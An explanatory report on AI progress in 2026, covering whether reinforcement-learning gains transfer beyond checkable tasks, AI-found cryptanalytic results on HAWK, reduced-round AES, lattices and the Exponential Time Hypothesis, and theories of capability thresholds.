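| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
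| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 69% for communication, which is hard to mark automatically, and 43% for building research infrastructure. The infrastructure tasks involve writing code, so they should rank near the top if checkability alone determined success, but they rank at the bottom. The communication tasks may have been shorter or simpler, so this doesn't prove that transfer is strong, but it does show that "checkable" is too broad a label to predict success on a particular job.

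Judgment seems to have improved more slowly. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These researchers work for the company that sells Codex, but their accounts suggest that agents are starting to do more than carry out instructions.

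AI might also speed up research even if its gains on checkable tasks carry over little to other tasks. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels, because persistence can uncover many easy improvements. The piece also quotes METR's guess, which relies on private data, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development needs open-ended research. But their Claude agents abandoned promising directions within hours, which fits poorly with Patel's claim about persistence.

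### The bear case of 2025

In early 2025, sceptics predicted that language models' gains from reinforcement learning would not carry over in any meaningful way beyond tasks that are easy to check. They expected it to produce tools that were reliable in particular settings but failed elsewhere. Using AI to mark answers in other fields would bring a one-off improvement. Small increases in the length of tasks that models could complete would require steeply rising amounts of training.

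Their opponents replied that practice in many different settings should teach general skills, such as planning and staying on task. They also thought developers could find ways to grade far more kinds of work automatically, for example by having models compete in games.

The prediction about task length has not held up well, at least for software. METR's 50% horizon grew about twelvefold in the year to February 2026, although developers also spent much more on training.

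The central claim is harder to judge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't count against it, because Lean can check proofs. Kirgis and colleagues' results support it, since the agents managed the engineering but failed at the judgment. OpenAI's October figures count somewhat against it, because success on longer research requests more than doubled, and real requests are messier than benchmark tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's success at playing a toy piano with a robot's body may also be a case of transfer, but outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained the model on robot control.

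Together, these results fit partial transfer better than no transfer. They don't refute the sceptics, who never said how much improvement would count as meaningful. A better version of their prediction would include a specific hard-to-check task, a score and a date.

### An experiment that could settle it

Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that they couldn't have been trained on, and checking whether the results match their general ability. He says this is difficult because outsiders don't know what a company has trained its model on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. He adds that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, which could make transfer look weaker than it is.

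A developer could run a cleaner experiment by making three copies of one model and disclosing all the training data. It would train one copy on mathematics, train another on a distant task such as designing research projects, and leave the third unchanged. The two trained copies would get the same amount of computation. Experts who didn't know which copy had produced which plan would then grade new research plans from all three. The share of the possible gain that transfers is

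T = (M − U)/(R − U)

- M is the research score of the copy trained on mathematics.
- R is the research score of the copy trained on research.
- U is the research score of the unchanged copy.

Suppose a model scores 30 on a task at first, 36 after training on mathematics and 50 after direct practice on the task. T is then 6/20, or 0.3, so training on mathematics brings 30% of the improvement that direct practice brings. A value near 1 would support the view that progress is even, and a value near 0 would support the view that it is uneven.

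The developer would need to repeat the experiment with several pairs of tasks and several sizes of model, because T might be high for planning and low for judging people, or might rise as models get larger. It would also have to check that the mathematics copy had not merely learned to follow the required format more carefully, which can raise a score without improving the research.

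## What AI has and has not done to cryptography

In 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several ciphers and a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. They also appear to have disproved a famous hypothesis about how hard certain problems are. These results are relevant to the claim that AI can never break codes, but none of the published attacks is practical against a cipher in wide use.

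### CryptanalysisBench

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in ciphers and related schemes. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, tested five models on 191 schemes. Most came from public competitions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs to choose encryption standards. The benchmark has two tiers and a challenge set:

- Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known practical attacks.
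- Tier 2 has 142 schemes for which, with four exceptions, the researchers found no published practical attack. They tested the models on full-strength schemes and on three weakened versions.
- The challenge set has shortened versions of seven production ciphers, including AES. Attacks on these versions exist on paper but would take too long to run.

The model reads a scheme's source code and writes a program to attack it, while a separate system holds the secret keys. The testers then run the program again with new keys. On tasks where a random guess would be right half the time, the program has to succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials, which guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the time.

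| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy version | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium version | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard version | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

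The last row overstates how well the models broke ciphers. They broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten had programming errors in the sample code and two had incomplete specifications. Only two, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in the design. Two models independently found a way to recover SpoC's 128-bit key, and Claude Mythos 5 exposed an error in KINDI's published security proof. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before. NIST had considered both schemes as candidates but selected neither.

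The models may succeed less often from one tier to the next because they lack skill or because no practical attack exists. Lack of skill is clearly part of the reason, since no model broke SIKE, a Tier 1 scheme that researchers had already broken in about an hour on a laptop. On most of the Tier 1 tasks they failed, the models found the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working program.

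The difficulty of the schemes also rises steeply. The best known attacks on AES take about 2⁴⁰ steps for six rounds, up from 2¹⁶ for five, and about 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. A model that can break six rounds in an afternoon might therefore make no visible progress on seven. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that some Tier 2 schemes may have no practical attack, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

Models might also have remembered the Tier 1 attacks from their training data. To check for this, the researchers included AIMer, a signature scheme whose efficient attack was published in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Four of the six models tested on AIMer found an attack in at least one setting, though none found the published paper's main method. This is modest evidence that models can do more than recall. The results are already dated because safeguards in GPT-5.6 and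 Claude Fable 5 prevented the researchers from testing them.

### HAWK and seven-round AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced two attacks that the company's researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. Each cost about $100,000 in model use.

The first is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. (A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it.) HAWK had survived two years of expert review at NIST. Claude took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify an attack that reduces the number of operations needed to break HAWK-256, a small version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should recover a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

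The attack roughly halves the bits of security of the larger versions, but it still takes exponential time, so they remain impractical to break. HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but larger keys would remove much of the efficiency that was the scheme's main attraction.

The second attack targets AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds and does not affect the full cipher. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier attack it builds on, a gain of about eight to ten bits. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take about 1.3 trillion years at a trillion messages a second. A different attack from 2016 needs fewer messages (2⁹⁷) but more computation, so which is better depends on how an attacker weighs the two.

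People contributed very little of the mathematics. The researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the mathematical objects behind the scheme, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. On AES, Claude first concluded that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy to find. A researcher told it to keep looking for something worth publishing, and gave it only three substantive prompts over the next three days. Claude then found the main idea. It had at first mistaken a lack of easy improvements for a lack of any improvement, and people who argue that a task is impossible can make the same mistake.

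Checking the AES result took much more human effort. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the method, because nobody can run an attack of that size. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers a key.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed the two results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considers the HAWK attack very meaningful because NIST might well have standardized the scheme and now probably won't. The attack made more thorough use of tools that specialists already had and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He calls the AES attack a small increment and isn't sure the speedup would survive if somebody worked out every detail.

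Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key cryptography than against ciphers such as AES. Those ciphers are designed to mix data in messy ways that are hard to untangle. Public-key schemes need a one-way problem with a tidy structure, and people have found only a handful. He thinks too few researchers have studied these problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

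Anthropic's preliminary results on other ciphers suggest that AI can also greatly improve attacks on shortened versions of ciphers like AES. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, takes about 2⁸⁶ steps. Anthropic says Claude found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company also reports a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent. Neither attack works on the full cipher.

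### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that unreleased Claude models had found. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that the company also released machine-checked proofs. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in 2024 and that are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

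A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography often hides a secret in a set of equations. A computer could solve exact equations with school algebra, so the scheme adds a small random error to each one. Finding the secret is then like finding the grid point nearest to a given position. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient general method for many dimensions.

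An unstructured lattice needs a large table of independent numbers to describe the equations. In a structured lattice, a fixed rule generates most of the table from a few numbers, so 256 numbers can replace a block of 65,536. This makes keys much smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on structured lattices.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks essentially treat structured lattices as if they were unstructured. Anthropic's algorithm instead uses their structure, and if the result is correct, very large structured lattices are easier for a quantum computer to break than unstructured ones of similar size.

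### Why a much faster algorithm can be useless

The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it takes about n^(c log n) steps when the number of blocks along one side of the system is fixed, where n is the size of each structured block and c is a constant. For earlier attacks, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to n.

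Suppose an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes n^(20 log₂ n), which equals 2^(20(log₂ n)²). These numbers are invented to show the effect:

| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

For large enough n, the new attack is faster than the old one by an enormous factor, but it is far slower at n = 256, the value that ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use. The review group estimates that the new algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to attack the smallest versions of the two standards. Even the older attacks on those versions are far beyond practical reach.

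The stronger versions of the standards also favor the defender. They increase k but keep n at 256, and the algorithm's advantage appears as n grows. A larger k also raises the exponent in the algorithm's running time.

The result could still matter in practice if somebody improves the constants. In the invented example, reducing the 20 to 1 would cut the work required for the new attack at n = 256 from 2¹²⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁴, well below the old attack's. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects researchers to improve the algorithm soon, and considers it a key question whether this will reduce the work needed to attack real systems.

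### Why confidence in the two kinds of lattice diverged

Anthropic wrote that the findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" and called them limited evidence that others might find more weaknesses. The company still ranks both standards among the best public-key systems. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

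Some of the papers give one reason for more confidence by showing how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains. If a fast method for problem A would also give a fast method for problem B, and B has resisted many years of attacks, researchers have more reason to believe that A is hard.

The other reason is that Anthropic reported no faster attack by quantum computers on unstructured lattices, and none by ordinary computers on either kind of lattice. How much this should reassure people depends on how hard Claude tried. The review group has therefore asked AI companies to publish which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they put into each.

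The review group has 21 members, all cryptographers independent of Anthropic. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because quantum computers much smaller than the new attack needs could break older systems such as RSA. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under a week. In 2019 he and a colleague had estimated 20 million. No such machine exists yet, but somebody could store encrypted messages now and read them once one is built.

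The group also advises organisations to use the highest security level they can, to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to design systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly. It wants NIST to standardise a wider range of public-key systems, even if they are less efficient. Ryan recommends no immediate change for systems that already use the lattice standards, because a rushed replacement could introduce mistakes.

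### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The lattice papers weakened a belief about one family of problems. In October, AI systems reportedly disproved a much broader belief about the limits of computation.

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition involves at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods reduce this to about 1.31ⁿ, or 2^(0.39n), but the exponent still grows in proportion to n.

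In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some fixed ε greater than zero, no method can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. If true, the hypothesis would rule out many methods slower than polynomial time, whereas a proof that P and NP differ would rule out only polynomial-time methods.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that an OpenAI model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that the proof checker Lean accepted it the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own refutation a few hours later. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic says Claude had also found the central algorithm on 16 October,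 without human input.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n/√(log n)))

The O leaves a constant factor unspecified, but log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below εn for every fixed ε > 0, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

The fraction shrinks so slowly that, even if the hidden constant were 1, the new method would not beat 2^(0.39n) until n reached about 2⁵⁶⁰. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The real constants are much larger than 1. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best known methods when the number of variables reaches about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion. His improvements reduce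 the exponent to 8.6 billion, but writing that number of variables in binary would still take 8.6 billion digits.

Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm built in broadly the same way could help solve general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. His paper is a single-author preprint written with Claude, so the exact figures deserve caution. But Tamindir notes that Anthropic also says in its own paper that the result has no bearing on solving such problems in practice.

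Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT organised an independent review of OpenAI's proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, but wrote that their involvement did not certify the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the version checked in Lean has a slightly slower running time than the one in the paper, but is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. By November several researchers were treating the hypothesis as false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says more cautiously that the preprints "claim to refute" it.

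### What survives without the hypothesis

Hundreds of papers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that other problems can't be solved quickly. Some of those limits no longer hold. The Cluster Editing problem, for example, is to add or remove at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Researchers had shown that, if the hypothesis was true, no algorithm could solve this in time that grows more slowly than exponentially in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) describes an algorithm that can.

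Most of the limits may need only a small change. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) but allows the new algorithms. They prove that many of the old limits still hold, in slightly weaker form, under this weaker assumption. For instance, a problem with an old lower limit of about 2^(√n) steps would still need more than 2^(n^0.49).

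The refutation doesn't break encryption either. Tamindir reports that Williams asked OpenAI about this early on, and the company was reasonably confident that the result didn't break any encryption system. Ciphers don't depend directly on the hardest cases of 3-SAT, and a method that is faster only on impossibly large inputs is no use against a real key. However, the Cryptography Incident Review Group says researchers have already used OpenAI's refutation to develop slightly faster attacks on very large structured lattices with ordinary computers.

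The refutation is still a serious warning about claims of impossibility. The hypothesis was about every possible method, and many specialists relied on it for 27 years, though not all of them believed it. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had long been sceptical and felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised.

### A proof that some methods will never work

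AI has also proved that some problems are hard. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released another later that day. Leslie Valiant proposed this in the late 1970s as an algebraic version of the claim that P and NP differ.

Both papers are about calculating a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The definitions for larger tables also differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly because the minus signs allow shortcuts, but nobody has found a fast way to calculate the permanent.

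The new proofs show that no fast method exists if a program may only add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof shows an n × n table needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, where Ω hides a constant, and that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly lower minimum. Both minimums exceed any given polynomial once n is large enough, but the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which is far more than either. Both proofs come with Lean files.

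This bound is also weak at ordinary sizes. If we ignore the hidden constant and take logarithms in base 2, it is n raised to the power of the cube root of log n, which is only n³ for a table with 2²⁷ (about 134 million) rows. Asymptotic results can therefore exaggerate a problem's security at practical sizes, as well as its vulnerability.

After AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The refutation showed that problems in NP can have faster methods than most people expected, although the new methods are still far from polynomial. He raised his estimate to 96% after the proofs about VP and VNP, which showed that at least one close relative of the P versus NP conjecture is true. These are one expert's informal estimates, but they are reasonable.

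### The RSA rumours

Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody had broken 2,048-bit RSA, which protects banking, websites and many company networks, when rumours spread in late November that an AI company had done so. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard the claim "from a few people". Metz also reports that Anthropic's stock price rose 15% amid the speculation.

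The announcement of 30 November explained at least part of the talk. Three days earlier, Aaronson had written in *Every call* (2026) that he knew of a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis that would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous results, but had no specific information about them. He took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about AI and mathematics had proved true, and because he thought it would be astonishing luck if every current system survived.

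An article by the news agency AFP in The Standard cites a report by the technology site The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told the company's researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption, because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". This is circumstantial evidence that OpenAI had found something dangerous, but it could have given the same instruction if it only feared that it might.

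A company with a practical attack on RSA could prove it without revealing the method by publishing the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories released as a challenge. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them. A company that wanted to keep its attack secret would not publish them, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't rule out an attack, but there is no public evidence that one exists.

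Governments have responded to the risk without confirming the rumours. Germany's cybersecurity agency told AFP that it couldn't rule out AI undermining current encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to "accelerate the transition" to quantum-resistant encryption, and described AI and quantum computing as a significant threat to existing protections. MeriTalk reports that a June memo from the White House budget office had already given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures.

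### Limits on known methods and limits on all methods

The events of 2026 affected several claims about what is too hard to compute. Some of these claims cover only known methods, while others cover every possible method.

| Claim | Which methods it covers | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking HAWK-256 takes about 2⁶⁴ operations | Known methods | Claude found one that takes about 2³⁸ |
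| Breaking full AES-128 takes nearly 2¹²⁸ operations | Known methods | No published AI result changed this |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number is impractical on ordinary computers | Known methods | Rumours of an attack, but no public evidence |
| Quantum computers need exponential time for structured lattice problems | All quantum methods, as a conjecture | Anthropic published a faster algorithm for some of these problems, useless at real key sizes |
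| Every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε | All methods, as a conjecture | OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations, useless at any practical size |
| No polynomial number of additions and multiplications can give the permanent | All methods of that kind, as a theorem | Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs |

A cipher's bits of security measure only the best known attack, but people who say that AI can't break the cipher usually cite them as support. The HAWK result is a clear example of AI lowering that number, although at a size nobody uses to protect real data.

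Some cryptographic schemes are still less likely to fail than others. Experts had studied HAWK for a few years, while full AES has withstood more than two decades of public attacks. If AI systems attack a scheme intensively and fail, that is a further reason to trust it. The evidence would be stronger if AI companies reported those failures as carefully as their successes.

No cipher in everyday use has been proved secure against every method of attack. Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough. A proof of security would have to give a minimum number of operations for breaking typical keys of the size people use, since a result that holds only for extremely large keys wouldn't show that a 256-bit key is safe.

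## A theory of capability thresholds

A theory that covered all four views would have to explain how overall progress can be steady while AI suddenly becomes able to do individual tasks, why some kinds of task lag for years, and why others may never be solved. No accepted theory does this. Researchers have developed partial accounts, and a simple model can show how these might fit together.

A capability threshold is the level of latent ability at which a system goes from mostly failing a task to mostly succeeding. (AI companies also use "threshold" to mean a level of danger that triggers safety measures.) The evidence that capability thresholds exist is fairly good. The logistic formula behind Epoch's index assumes them and fits most benchmark scores well. Repeated attempts at the same task also provide evidence for them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that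 in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

Nobody has established where the thresholds lie, why they might cluster, or how many separate abilities matter. The numbers in the following model are invented.

### A worked model

Suppose AI's ability starts at zero and rises by one unit a year, and AI masters each task when its ability reaches the task's threshold. If 100 tasks have thresholds spaced evenly over ten units, AI masters ten tasks every year, as people who believe in even progress would expect.

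If 80 of the thresholds instead lie between 6.0 and 6.5, and the other 20 are spread evenly over the rest of the range, progress is uneven even though ability rises at a constant rate. The AI solves about two tasks a year for six years, then 80 in six months, then about two a year again. Someone who extrapolated from the number of tasks solved in the first three years would have predicted about 21 successes by year ten, but the true number is 100.

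The general rule is

tasks falling per year = growth in ability per year × thresholds per unit of ability

A burst can therefore come from faster growth in ability or from many tasks having similar thresholds, and a count of solved tasks isn't enough to tell which.

The theory produces lasting gaps between tasks if it includes a second ability, such as handling objects, that grows by only 0.2 units a year. AI can do a task that needs four units of the main ability and none of the slow one in year 4. If the task also needs two units of the slow ability, AI can't do it until year 10, even if the main ability grows twice as fast. Transfer between the abilities would bring that date forward. If each unit gained in the main ability also added 0.2 units to the slow one, the slow ability would grow twice as fast and AI could do the task in year 5.

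When the capability threshold rises with the size of the problem, a system of any given ability will fail on large enough problems. Suppose a system with ability C can search through 2^(40 + 4C) keys, so that each unit of ability adds four bits to the key length it can search. The threshold for an n-bit key is then (n − 40)/4.

| Key length | Threshold if the attacker tries every key | Threshold with a method that needs only the square root of the work |
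|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 5 | Already passed |
| 80 bits | 10 | 0 |
| 128 bits | 22 | 6 |
| 256 bits | 54 | 22 |

Keys of up to 80 bits can be broken within ten years, and a 128-bit key stays secure for 22 years. An owner who adds more than four bits a year stays ahead as long as the attacker has to try every key. In reality, physical limits would also constrain the search, so the attacker's ability might never reach the higher thresholds.

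The last column shows how an infeasible task can become feasible without any change in ability. If ability is at 7 when somebody finds the faster method, the 128-bit key can be broken that day. Claude's attack on HAWK lowered a threshold in this way. When an AI system finds the method itself, finding it is another task with its own threshold. Claiming that a code is unbreakable in principle then means claiming that no such method exists.

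Better methods lower thresholds in ordinary problems too. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of two cyclists who start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour. Adding up the fly's ever-shorter trips gives the total distance it travels, but this takes five steps and the sum of an infinite series. It is much easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Someone who has never heard of an infinite series can solve the puzzle this way.

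This model can reproduce all four views, but that is only weak evidence for it, because a model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce almost anything. The model would be more convincing if researchers could explain where the thresholds come from. The four main candidate explanations each use a different measure of ability, so combining them would require a way to convert between measures.

### Skills learned in discrete units

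Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain why a model's average error falls smoothly as it gets larger while some of its abilities appear suddenly. They assume three things:

- Predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
- Some quanta reduce error more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
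- How often a quantum is useful follows a power law, so a few come up constantly and most come up rarely.

If p is how often the quantum with rank k is useful, and L is the average error of a network that has learned the first n quanta, then

p ∝ k^(−(α + 1))

L − L∞ ∝ n^(−α)

Here α is a constant that sets how quickly usefulness drops with rank, and L∞ is the error that would remain if a network learned everything. With α at 0.4, the hundredth quantum comes up about 630 times less often than the first. A network that learns ten times as many quanta has about 40% as much avoidable error.

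The number of quanta a network learns depends on its size and its training data. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large learns ten times as many, and avoidable error falls as a power law in network size with exponent α. If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, rare quanta require much more text, and avoidable error falls as a power law in the amount of data with the smaller exponent α/(α + 1). If α is 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 for size and about 0.29 for data.

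Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some of which came up far more often than others. In each puzzle, the network received 100 bits and had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, which the researchers had built into these puzzles.

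The theory fits real language less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the error of seven language models from the Pythia family, the largest with 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million pieces of text. Average error fell with size at an exponent of 0.083 for the six smaller models, but the largest broke the trend. At that exponent, halving the avoidable error takes about 4,200 times as many parameters. On some pieces of text, the error dropped at one particular size, as the theory suggests, but on most it fell at several sizes. They say that predicting most pieces of text may draw on several quanta at once. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since both sudden and gradual improvement now fit it.

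Later researchers have found problems with the theory's details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps. It proposes an alternative in which networks learn skills one after another, like falling dominoes. This alternative seems to match published results on training steps better, though the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes how models improve.

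*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to cases where developers are running out of text. Reading the same text repeatedly doesn't add examples of rare skills, so the number of quanta a model learns depends on both its size and how much distinct text it is trained on. Enlarging the network can't make up for a shortage of text, so the shortage acts like the slow ability in the worked model.

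If the theory is right, whether progress looks even depends on how people measure it. Each tenfold increase in size adds nine times as many quanta as the network already had, so new skills arrive in ever larger batches. But the new skills are needed less often, so each batch reduces the average error by less than the one before. Average error would fall smoothly, even while specialists in obscure subjects kept being surprised.

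### Combinations of skills

Many tasks need several skills at once. Suppose a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to understand pronouns and the word "because", and to know something about councils and demonstrations. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, calculate how quickly models should improve at such combinations. They make these assumptions:

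- Each piece of text requires a fixed number of skills, which nature picks at random from a very large set.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood the text.
- The model's errors on these questions closely follow its excess loss, which is its prediction error beyond the unavoidable uncertainty of language.
- Excess loss roughly halves when developers make both the model and its training text ten times as large.

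The last assumption comes from measurements of real models. One well-known fit is

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. The 1.61 is the unavoidable part, and the other two terms are the excess. A tenfold increase in N divides its term by 2.2, and a tenfold increase in D divides its term by 1.9.

Arora and Goyal then imagine joining texts in pairs. If a model makes mistakes on 5% of single texts, it makes a mistake in at most 10% of the pairs. After a tenfold increase in scale, it makes mistakes on 2.5% of single texts and at most 5% of pairs, so the larger model does at least as well on pairs as the smaller one did on single texts. With some random-graph theory, the same reasoning applies to skills. Each tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills that a model can combine at a given level of competence, from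 one to two, then four, then eight.

The theory implies that models can combine skills in ways that don't appear in their training text. With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far too many for the text to cover. A model that is competent at even a tenth of these sets can't have memorized each of those from examples.

The theory could also explain why many capabilities cross their thresholds close together. There are 4,950 ways to choose two skills from 100, but 3.9 million ways to choose four, so a model that goes from combining two skills to combining four could learn millions of new combinations. But the theory doesn't imply that the model learns them all at once. Arora and Goyal say that performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale, and prefer the term "slow emergence".

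The theorem guarantees only a slow minimum rate of improvement. Making the model and its training text ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computation. If computation grows fourfold a year, the number of skills a model can combine would take more than three years to double, while METR's time horizons have recently doubled in about four months. These rates don't contradict each other, because task length and the number of combined skills are different quantities, but larger scale alone probably explains only a small part of the recent pace.

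The theory also explains little about uneven progress. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as everyday writing, finance and mathematics, but they can't predict how fast errors fall within each cluster. The guarantee covers most combinations of skills on average, so it doesn't establish when a model will manage a particular one. They do predict that models learn skills more effectively from complex text, which uses more skills per passage, than from simple text with the same prediction error. They knew of no study that had tested this.

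*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) describes how the ability to combine skills could appear more abruptly. It assumes that a model that has seen enough text combining skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. As training data grow, these links connect more skills, and beyond a certain amount of computation the model can suddenly combine most pairs.

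The mathematics of random networks illustrates how sharp this could be. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills and can combine any two that are connected by a chain of links. If each skill has half a link on average, the model can combine only about 0.1% of pairs. If each has two, it can combine about 64%. Quadrupling the number of links therefore increases the number of usable pairs more than 600-fold. Real models may be unable to follow long chains, in which case the rise would be less sharp.

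### A constant failure rate

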